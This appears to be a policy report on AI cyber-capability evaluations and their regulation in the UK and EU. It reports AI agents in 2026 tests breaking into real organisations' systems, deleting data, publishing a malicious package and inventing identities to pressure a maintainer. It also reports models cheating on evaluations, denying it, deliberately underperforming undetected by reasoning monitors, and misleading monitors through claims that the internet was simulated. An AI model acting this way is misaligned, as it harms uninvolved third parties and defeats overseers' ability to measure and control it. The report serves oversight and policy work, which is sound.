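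| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 50 tries at that rate | Cost of the test at $85 per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% | $850 |
| 20 | 14% | over 99.9% | $1,700 |
| 60 | 5% | 92% | $5,100 |
| 300 | 1% | 39% | $25,500 |

Computing costs alone do not justify stopping at ten attempts. People to read the records of what each agent did are scarcer than computing power, and AISI reads these records by hand for its published capability results. A statute could let the assessor choose the number of attempts but set the acceptable risk, for example by requiring 95% confidence that a model's success rate is below 5%. A rule that cleared any model with no success in ten attempts would pass a model with a true success rate of 5% about 60% of the time.

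Small numbers of attempts also make it harder to compare models. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had been equally capable, the newer one would still have come out at least this far ahead by chance in nearly one comparison in five. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is a further reason to think it was better. Counting completed steps also helps, because it can distinguish between models that never finish.

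All these calculations assume that the attempts are independent. If a broken tool stops the agent at the same step every time, 60 failures provide little more information than one. AISI once ran a puzzle that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, so even repeated failures would have shown nothing about the model. Real attacks are not independent either. A clumsy attempt may alert other potential victims and lower the attacker's chances, while an attacker who learns from each failure would do better than the formula predicts.

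### Why a score can be wrong

The statistics also assume that the test brought out the model's full ability. No model that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, an assessor could have recorded a thousand failures in a thousand runs and reported a tiny upper bound on the success rate of models that could finish the range with more tokens. The number of tokens needed grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task, so a low limit cuts off the hardest tasks first. Models solved about 8% of AISI's puzzles only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more. Newer models also gain more from a larger budget, so a limit that was adequate for last year's model may be too low for this year's.

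AISI now tests models at several token budgets. If a score is still rising at the largest budget, AISI treats it as a minimum. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which more tokens no longer let a model solve harder tasks. A law could likewise accept a low score only once extra tokens had stopped raising it. This would not detect a low score caused by a poor scaffold. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone cannot show whether further engineering would let a model solve more tasks. Reading the transcripts, the full records of each attempt, can at least show whether an agent failed because of the task or because of its tools.

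A score can also be too high if the model saw the test or its solution in training. AISI (2024) had experts write ten private puzzles to rule this out. The risk remains with better models. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's score on one security benchmark fell from 100% to 39% when the benchmark's makers rebuilt it without historical flaws. Some of that drop may be because the new flaws were harder, but an assessor who used only the old version could not have told whether the 100% score was too high.

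AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for cheating sometimes tried to get the flag by breaking the rules, for example by searching the internet for the answer or attacking the software that ran the test. The rates ranged from 7.8% of attempts for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others. When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they said it was wrong less than half the time.

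AISI uses a second AI model to flag suspicious attempts, and its staff read the transcripts before it publishes a capability result. To the best of its knowledge, no successful cheat has inflated a published score. It acknowledges that these checks may become less effective as models improve, and that pressure to release models quickly may leave outside testers too little time to carry them out. Since July 2026, when agents in one of its tests acted against real people and organisations, AISI has been tightening limits on agents' internet access. This should prevent one common way of cheating, but it also makes the tests less realistic, because a real attacker would have that access.

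Many models can tell when they are in a test. In early 2026, an agent in one of AISI's sealed environments worked out the institute's name and the probable identity of a staff member, despite countermeasures. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation, found signs of such awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at a high reasoning setting. This awareness matters more in AISI's simulations of unauthorised attacks than in capture-the-flag puzzles, where the model can already tell from the instructions that it is doing an exercise. In the simulations, a model that behaves well only because it suspects a test would look safer than it is.

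The hardest problem is a model that deliberately underperforms. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that when the model was told to do badly in evaluations, it could do so undetected by monitors that read its reasoning. Because the model was following instructions, the experiment does not show that a model hides underperformance without being told to. OpenAI also found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to put incriminating information there, which makes such monitors less useful. Extra attempts would not help against a model that deliberately underperformed in a hacking test, because it could fail 300 attempts as easily as ten.

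Testers have only partial ways to detect deliberate underperformance. In December 2025 AISI published an exercise that compared ten detection methods. An assessor can also check whether a new model does worse than its predecessor, but AISI has found that newer models do worse on between 10% and 30% of individual tasks anyway, so a few surprising failures are weak evidence that a model is underperforming on purpose. OpenAI says the field needs ways of examining models that go beyond reading their reasoning. Most such methods would require more access than an ordinary customer has, and a tester who relies on a developer's voluntary cooperation gets only the access the developer agrees to provide.

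### AISI's legal position

AISI publishes its findings, and its partner the National Cyber Security Centre turns them into advice for businesses, but neither step binds the developer. Anthropic voluntarily limited access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the level in its own policy at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. It then released the model widely in September 2026. OpenAI added safeguards, but no British law required it to wait for AISI's opinion.

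A compulsory scheme could easily give AISI less access than it has now. A law that only gave it a right to test models on sale would not cover early versions or versions with their filters off, both of which it currently gets by agreement. The statute would have to explicitly require access to these versions and to the model's full reasoning, with enough time to check the results.

On 12 October 2026 the government announced a package of measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reports that the plans include changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents. AISI published its own views on good technical practice the same day and said it would develop them with industry. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes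 the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow. On 17 November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that AISI still had no power to compel a company to share a model.

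## Tests in 2026 in which AI models broke into real systems

Measuring a model's full hacking ability is itself dangerous. AISI and the developers switch off a model's filters, set it a hard target and let it try many times. In such tests in 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into the systems of organisations that were not involved, and agents in one of AISI's tests tried to do the same. A law that made testing compulsory would lead to more of these tests, so it would have to regulate the assessors as well as the models.

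### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI used its own computers to run the first of these tests to become public. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a software flaw into a working exploit. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. The agent could fetch software packages through Artifactory, a storage service with internet access on OpenAI's internal network.

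OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several missed chances to prevent it. In May, agents in training runs began leaving each other notes in Artifactory, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. One internal team saw signs of this, but the leaders of the security response in July did not know about the notes. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. The staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

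The agents were looking for answers to their tasks and inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, might hold them. Between 11 and 13 July they broke in, ran code on 41 of the production systems that serve its datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts on several other online services. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the break-in did not improve their scores. Most of the agents already had the correct answer but kept going because they wrongly expected the grading software to reject it.

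Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system and reported no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to the agents. On 20 July, OpenAI connected them to the intrusion and told Hugging Face. It disclosed its role publicly on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

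### An open connection at a testing company

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic started the review on 23 July and had found three break-ins by the next day, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three happened in capture-the-flag tests built by Irregular, the company behind the FrontierCyber benchmark. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew it was open. The prompts also did not limit where the models could look for the flag.

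Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It entered a database holding several hundred rows of live data, downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped without being told to.

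Anthropic informed Irregular and began contacting the three companies on 27 July. The two it could reach at first had not noticed anything. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case that its first search had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after finding no way to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

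Irregular's tests also affected other developers. On 5 August Meta confirmed that its model Muse Spark had exploited a flaw to enter another company's systems. Meta's statement, which Willison (2026) quotes, attributed the model's internet access to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". ComplexDiscovery reports that on 4 August OpenAI disclosed a separate incident in an Irregular test.

Google's case was the last to become public. In May, Gemini entered protected systems at three companies. *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Irregular says it notified every affected developer in late July. Google confirmed the break-ins only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had learned of them. Google says it made sure the three companies knew. Gemini reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies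 in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

### The case at AISI

AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but did not tell them what they must not do with it. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it says harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided.

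AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI told GitHub, the code-sharing site where the agent had made its attempt, about the incident before publishing its account on 4 August.

| Test | First known break-in or attempt | Developer or tester learned of it | Affected parties told | Made public |
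|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | 11 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, first three cases | April | 24 July | from 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | by 9 September | 9 September |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | by 4 August | 4 August |
| Meta | not given | not given | not given | 5 August |
| Google | May | late July | not given | 18 September |

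### Configuration error or reckless model

Meta blamed its contractor. A source told CNN (2026) that there had been a rare "issue in the setup" and that testing standards needed to rise. Google said Gemini had wrongly treated the three sites as part of the test and had stopped each time it identified them as real. In July, Anthropic similarly described its own cases as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a failure to train the model to behave as intended).

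This reading has good support. No model in Anthropic's incidents had to escape from anything, and Anthropic still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed. The prompts also gave the models a false description of their situation.

By September Anthropic had revised its explanation of the models' conduct, which it now attributes partly to biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its surroundings are real, and partly to recklessness in pursuing a task. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then argued that the internet was simulated, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the transcript with edited evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference to its actions, and it stopped only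 when the proof was unambiguous.

In July, Anthropic was reassured that its most recent model, the internal research model, had stopped once it recognised a real target. But when Anthropic used the same method to re-run the model from the same moment, it stopped in only about 5.5% of attempts.

Some models also behaved much worse than others in the same set-up, which a configuration error cannot explain. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 went beyond the task in 9 of 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The true gap may be smaller, because some agents reused accounts left behind by earlier agents, so the runs were not independent. But Anthropic found a similar pattern when it recreated a misconfigured test in a simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The software that ran the simulation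 tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the ranking of the models is more informative than the rates.

Anthropic says one of its own decisions probably contributed. While training Mythos 5, it tried exercises that reward a model for accepting that a legitimate obstacle makes a task impossible. Employees preferred a version trained without these exercises, and Anthropic released that version, a decision it now calls a mistake.

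OpenAI concluded that its agents had cheated, persisted with seemingly impossible tasks, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. It also blamed its own missing safeguards and slow response to early warnings. In a later experiment, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran them with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT. Capability tests deliberately remove many such protections, so a model may be most dangerous during testing.

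For a regulator, the two explanations lead to different duties. Developers can train models to stop when they reach a real target, but an assessor cannot rely on that training, because the assessor may be the first outsider to find out whether it worked. The assessor must therefore ensure that a model that misbehaves cannot reach real systems.

### What a rule would have to require of assessors

More rigorous testing puts outsiders at greater risk because it requires more runs. Ruling out a success rate above 5% takes about 60 attempts. If agents had open internet access and acted against outsiders as often as in AISI's exercise, they would do so in about five of those attempts. The rate in the first three cases Anthropic found was far lower: six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That total includes every run in which a model could have reached the internet, whether or not it did,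 so the rate for runs with a working connection must be higher.

The first duty would be to check isolation before each run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what the company now asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, the test environment should have no internet access, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, and state in the prompt what it may and may not touch. Checking the connection would probably have prevented the break-ins at Irregular, but it might not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which got out through unknown flaws in a sandbox that the company had tested and validated. A rule should therefore also require a second, independent barrier and a new check after every repair.

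The tasks need checking too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes during the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic asks testers to confirm that each challenge has a solution. They can't do this when an agent searches current software for new flaws, because nobody knows whether any exist. In those tests, the agent should at least have a way to give up, which the early version of Opus 4.6 lacked. Fictional targets also need names that no real company uses. CTech reports that Irregular is working on more systematic checks of this kind.

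Live monitoring would be the second duty. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The filters on public products are a poor substitute because they block hacking, which the tests require. Anthropic's filters flagged more than 40% of the steps in each of the three transcripts it tried. The monitor needs a list of the targets in scope and must react when an agent goes beyond them.

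Monitoring also has to cover more than the model's reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it relied on the model's written claims that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. But the monitor caught the internal research model's break-in only because that model wrote about the harm it had done. An assessor should therefore run one check on the reasoning and another on actions and network traffic alone.

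On 27 June, nobody at OpenAI acted on an alert. The company now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A statute could adopt the same default and give the assessor power to stop a run without asking the developer. It should also treat a stopped run as unfinished, so that a developer waiting to release a product has no reason to press for the run to continue.

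Victims need prompt notice because they may not discover a break-in themselves. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not ensure this, because a company's 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach of personal data to its regulator starts only when the company learns of the breach. A testing rule could set a deadline that starts when the assessor or developer first has good reason to suspect that a model has reached an outside system. It should also require an assessor to warn its other clients at once, since a single fault at Irregular affected several developers. Compulsory testing could make such faults more common if a few approved assessors did most of the testing.

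Existing rules cover little of this. Anthropic's practices come closest to a standard, but they apply only to its own testing partners and depend on those partners' agreement. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular promises a white paper on running such tests securely. On 7 August, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta that the country could not wait for a worse incident before establishing federal standards for testing, containment and disclosure. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU's supervisor for such models, but does not require them to tell the company whose systems a model entered. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a US bill called the AI Kill Switch Act would exempt incidents during structured testing from its reporting duty.

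Liability is the least settled issue. In the PyPI case, Irregular's environment had an open connection, while Anthropic wrote a prompt that misdescribed the test and trained a model whose conduct it now calls reckless. The security company whose database the model entered had no part in the test, and Anthropic and Irregular hold most of the evidence about who was at fault. Criminal hacking laws are hard to apply because offences such as those in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally require knowing or intentional access. The security company could sue for negligence, but it would have to prove what a careful tester would have done, which the industry has not yet agreed on.

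A statute could make the developer compensate the victim regardless of fault, then let the developer recover the money from the assessor under their contract. The victim would not have to work out which company was responsible, and the developer is usually better able to pay. ComplexDiscovery puts Irregular's valuation in September 2025 at $450 million, and an agent that disabled a bank or a group of hospitals could cause more damage than a company of that size could cover. The arrangement would be harder to defend if the government chose the assessor, because the developer would be paying for the mistakes of an assessor it had not picked. The law would then have to require the assessor to carry enough insurance, or commit public money to cover the loss.

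## The EU AI Act and models able to carry out cyberattacks

Unlike AISI, the European Commission has the legal power to demand access to the most capable AI models, test them and fine developers that refuse. It has had this power since 2 August 2026 under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which also requires developers to evaluate these models themselves. But developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, and the details of what to test are in a voluntary code of practice.

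### Which models the duty covers

The duty applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A systemic risk arises from the abilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm, for example to public security.

Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A common rule of thumb estimates this figure as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than three times the threshold.

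A developer may contest the presumption by showing that the model's abilities do not create a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the computing threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It can count autonomy and access to tools towards designation, and both matter for hacking. This approach is close to the Frontier Model Forum's recommendation to use computing power as a first signal and then correct for ability.

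Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the duty also applies to open-source models with systemic risk.

### What developers must test

Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Developers must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the models from theft or attack. The article does not mention hacking ability, how many attempts a model should get at a test, or a pass mark.

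Those details come from the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which lists "cyber offence" as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The term covers helping less skilled people carry out large, sophisticated attacks and helping skilled attackers do more damage with them. The chapter's examples include finding vulnerabilities automatically and writing exploits.

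Developers that do not sign the code must show the Commission in some other adequate way that they comply. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign. According to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, such codes have limited legal effect, and signing one does not create a presumption that the developer has obeyed the law.

Under the Code, a company defines its own risk tiers for each named risk, mainly by what a model can do, and decides how much risk it will accept. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model has reached. The company may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable after allowing a safety margin. Two companies could therefore get identical results on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, and make opposite release decisions without either breaking the Code. When OpenAI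 released GPT-6 Astra in September after rating its hacking ability "Critical", the AI Office could question the company's reasoning, but the release did not need the Office's prior approval.

The Code is more demanding about test methods. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must adjust a model's computing time, tools, scaffold and training to match the abilities of the people who might misuse it. This should prevent a developer from passing a model after a half-hearted test. However, potential attackers range from novices to intelligence services, and the Code does not set a token budget, which AISI found can heavily affect scores.

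### When a developer needs outside evaluators

Signatories must normally have independent evaluators test the model as well. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the access these evaluators should get, including to the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests that 20 working days is enough for most evaluations.

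Under one of two exceptions, a developer can skip outside evaluation if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A shortage of evaluators would make this exception common, and the break-ins of 2026 may have made some laboratories more cautious about taking on evaluations.

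The other is that the new model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the process. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* bases this comparison on benchmark scores and other characteristics, such as the models' architecture. In practice, developers usually have enough information to compare a new model only with their own earlier models.

This exception is reasonable for a minor update, but it depends on benchmarks that can still measure differences between models. Mythos Preview had already reached the top score on AISI's longest puzzles, so they could not have shown that its newer version was better at taking over a network. A developer that relied on the puzzles alone might have called the two versions similarly safe. The AI Office could prevent this by rejecting any comparison based on a test that the earlier model had nearly completed.

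### One model, from training to release

Suppose a company plans to build the 400-billion-parameter model described above. It has signed the Code and intends to sell access in Europe. The table lists the deadlines it would face under the Act and the Code.

| Stage | What the company does | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|
| Before the main training run | Estimates that training will take 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations | A notification within two weeks |
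| Within four weeks of notifying, and at least two weeks before release | Adopts a safety framework with its tiers for cyber offence | The framework, within five working days |
| During development | Runs lighter tests at points it has set in advance | No routine report |
| Before release | Completes a full risk assessment, with outside evaluators | No routine report |
| Release | Decides that the risk is acceptable | A Model Report, including any reports by outside evaluators |
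| After release | Monitors use and repeats the assessment when circumstances change | Reports of serious incidents, and an updated Model Report at least every six months if the model is among the company's most capable |

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what the framework might look like for a hypothetical developer. The developer's second tier for cyber offence begins when a model can take over a small, undefended network without human help. The outside evaluators find that the model finishes The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, so it has reached that tier. The developer adds filters and, for the first few months, gives access only to security firms it has vetted, a measure the Code gives as an example. It then decides the remaining risk is acceptable.

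The AI Office has known about the model since before training began and has read the company's tiers. But it may not receive the test results and the reasons for releasing the model until the day of release. The Code lets a company acting in good faith send the full report up to 15 working days later, provided it sends a shorter interim report without delay. Customers may already be using the model by the time the AI Office finds any serious error.

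The delay matters less when the company keeps the model on its own servers, because it can still withdraw access. Once a company publishes the parameters, nobody can recall the copies. A better rule for open-weight models would require the full report several weeks before release. The same rule would make sense for any model that has reached a tier its developer considers dangerous.

### When the Commission tests a model itself

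Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The Office can do this if the information a company has supplied is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific advisory panel. These are powers to investigate particular models, and the Act does not create a routine government test like AISI's.

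The Commission can use this power to get more access than AISI has by agreement. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, adopted on 20 July 2026, allows it to request the model's parameters, its source code and the same access that the developer's employees have. The developer must remove technical limits that would seriously hamper the test. A developer could not satisfy such a request by offering only the public version of the model with its refusals switched on.

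The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. This stops a company from learning the test questions and training its next model on them. It also removes a safeguard, because OpenAI and Anthropic now rely on monitoring to catch a model that reaches real systems during a test. The Commission's testers would have to do that monitoring themselves. The regulation requires outside experts to protect confidential information, but its rules on access and experts do not require an isolated test environment or a person to watch the test.

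The Commission may have difficulty finding experts. Before appointing one, it must consider the expert's contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. Most experienced laboratories earn their money from the companies they would be testing. Irregular, for example, has run tests for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Such contracts do not automatically exclude a laboratory, but the Commission will have few candidates with recent experience of testing the strongest models unless it applies the rule loosely and lets contractors assess their own customers.

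The Commission can respond to a bad result by requiring safeguards, restricting sales or ordering a company to withdraw the model. In an urgent case, the July regulation also lets the Commission issue a temporary order keeping a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only initial evidence that the company has broken the Act and a risk of serious damage to, for example, health. This is the closest EU law comes to a power to stop a release. But a Model Report that arrives on release day is too late for this, so the AI Office would have to learn of the danger from another source.

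Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million. The Commission can impose a fine for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models, for giving misleading information or for refusing access to a model. It must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and the company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

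### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers have had to follow these rules since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, just before enforcement began. It postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but left Articles 51 to 55, 92 and 101 unchanged.

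The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler found them more complicated than the title suggests.

The break-ins during tests then became the first major case. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the AI Office's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic. On 24 November, Uuk (2026) wrote in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning both companies. On 4 December, the Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that both companies were expected to face investigative proceedings.

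Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The companies' best argument is the Act's exclusion for research and testing before a model goes on the market, which IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* describes. The clearest candidate for this exclusion is the internal research model that broke into one company's application during Anthropic's tests. The exclusion would not help a developer retesting a model already on sale.

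The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", a phrase the Act uses for planned trials of an AI system outside a laboratory. The models entered real companies' systems, but the developers meant the tests to stay in sealed environments, so this limit may not apply. The Commission has a stronger argument where a developer later sold the model. Article 55 covers systemic risks that arise from a model's development as well as from its sale or use, so the developer should have taken a break-in during development into account before release.

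Under a narrow reading, the law would require developers to test the most capable models thoroughly before selling them but would not regulate the tests, even though such tests have caused some of the most serious known incidents. An amendment could close this gap by making the duties to report incidents and contain models apply to all testing of a model once its developer has notified the Commission.

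### Hacking agents built on someone else's model

A small firm could rent the 400-billion-parameter model and add a scaffold that lets it search networks, write exploits and record what worked. Article 55 would not require the firm to test this agent, because the firm has not trained a model.

The firm might train the model further on records of successful attacks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a company that modifies a model as the developer of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For this model, a third is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Training it on 10 billion tokens of hacking records would take about 2.4 × 10²² operations, one five-hundredth of that. The firm could make the model much better at breaking into networks while staying far below the limit.

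The original developer's tests are supposed to cover part of this gap, since the Code requires testers to use scaffolds and training that a likely attacker might use. But testers cannot anticipate every agent that customers will build over the next year. The AI Office would have to rely on the original developer to notice such an agent, update its report and cut off the firm's access. The developer cannot cut off access if the model's parameters are public.

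A firm could also train its own smaller model for hacking. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a fifth of the threshold. The Commission could designate the model only if it could also do many other tasks, because a model that could only hack would not be a general-purpose model, however dangerous it was.

The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office new powers over complete AI systems, including the power to inspect business premises and impose daily penalties. The Office now supervises systems whose developer also made the underlying model, with exceptions for some regulated products. It would therefore supervise a hacking agent that OpenAI builds on its own model, while national authorities would supervise the small firm's agent. In both cases, the authorities can enforce only the duties that the Act imposes on such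 systems, which do not include those in Article 55. A modification rule based on new abilities, rather than on computing power, would address the problem more directly. It could require a new test whenever a company sells an agent that can attack networks without human direction.

### Internal, research and military use

A company might use its strongest model without ever selling it. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model also counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into a system that it sells or puts into service. Models used only for internal processes can be exempt, but not if they have systemic risk. A company that used a model with systemic risk in its own European offices might therefore have to follow the rules.

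This protection is weaker than it looks because it rests on a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret a law but cannot create a duty by itself. The Act also defines putting a system into service as supplying it for use in the EU. A company that used a model only in California, to find flaws or to help build its successor, could argue that it had neither sold the model nor put it into service in the EU, even though an attack by the model could reach European computers.

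The Act also excludes models that a developer creates and uses solely for scientific research. A university may need this exclusion to study hacking agents, and most universities could not afford to train a model above the threshold anyway. The exclusion ends when the developer offers the model commercially.

The military exclusion covers AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a developer sells a general-purpose model to both an army and the public, Article 55 still applies to the model, but not to the army's attack system built on it. A model made only for an intelligence agency would probably be entirely exempt, because the Act leaves national security to the member states. The public would then have to rely on the agency to test the model.

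### Access to Mythos and the July Action Plan

Article 92 lets the Commission access a model to check compliance and investigate risks, but European organisations have no right to use the model for their own defence. When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, a European bank or cybersecurity agency needed Anthropic's permission to search its own software with the model.

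Three months later, on 7 July, the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objected to this kind of dependence. It accepted that developers may have good safety reasons to limit access but complained that their criteria were often unclear and decisions were often made outside Europe. The Commission plans to work with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, on a "European Blueprint" for access, to be published by the end of 2026. The Blueprint will set out which organisations should qualify, what security they need and what to do if a developer or a foreign government withdraws access, but it will not oblige developers to give anyone access.

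The plan also addresses the shortage of evaluators. Most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU, so the Commission intends to fund an EU evaluation capacity in 2027, which must cover cybersecurity. The Commission will also propose criteria for outside evaluators under the Code, which could make it harder for developers to claim that no qualified evaluator is available. The new body will advise on risks and safeguards but will not certify models, and developers will be free to choose another evaluator.

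ENISA's role is to test how useful AI is for defence. It is due to open a secure testing platform with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, by the end of 2026. Hospitals, power companies and public authorities could use the platform to test how well a model finds flaws, repairs them or responds to an intrusion before they use it on their own networks. The platform will include cyber ranges that imitate critical infrastructure, mostly adapted from existing ones.

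This would be more relevant to a hospital considering a patching agent than anything in Article 55. The hospital could test the agent on a copy of a network like its own and see whether a patch disrupted a device. But participation is voluntary, and participants must arrange their own access to a model and pay their own costs. A small hospital might be unable to do either.

The Commission says that the platform will not check whether models comply with the AI Act. This separation makes sense because a model can be good at defence and still be dangerous if misused. But evaluators would still benefit from seeing the platform's results, because a model that learned to move through a simulated hospital network while defending it would also have shown what it could do as an attacker.

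The plan leaves participants responsible for their own testing methods. The Commission published it four days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, when few people outside the AI companies knew that agents could escape such tests. ENISA will control access to the platform, so it could require every participant to prove, before starting an agent, that its test is isolated from the internet.

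## EU product law and automated defence tools

A company that rents a model and turns it into a defensive agent has no duty under EU law to test the model's hacking ability, but it still sells a product. The AI Act has a category of high-risk AI systems, separate from its rules on general-purpose models, and the Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for most software and connected devices. Neither law requires anyone to measure how effective a defensive tool is.

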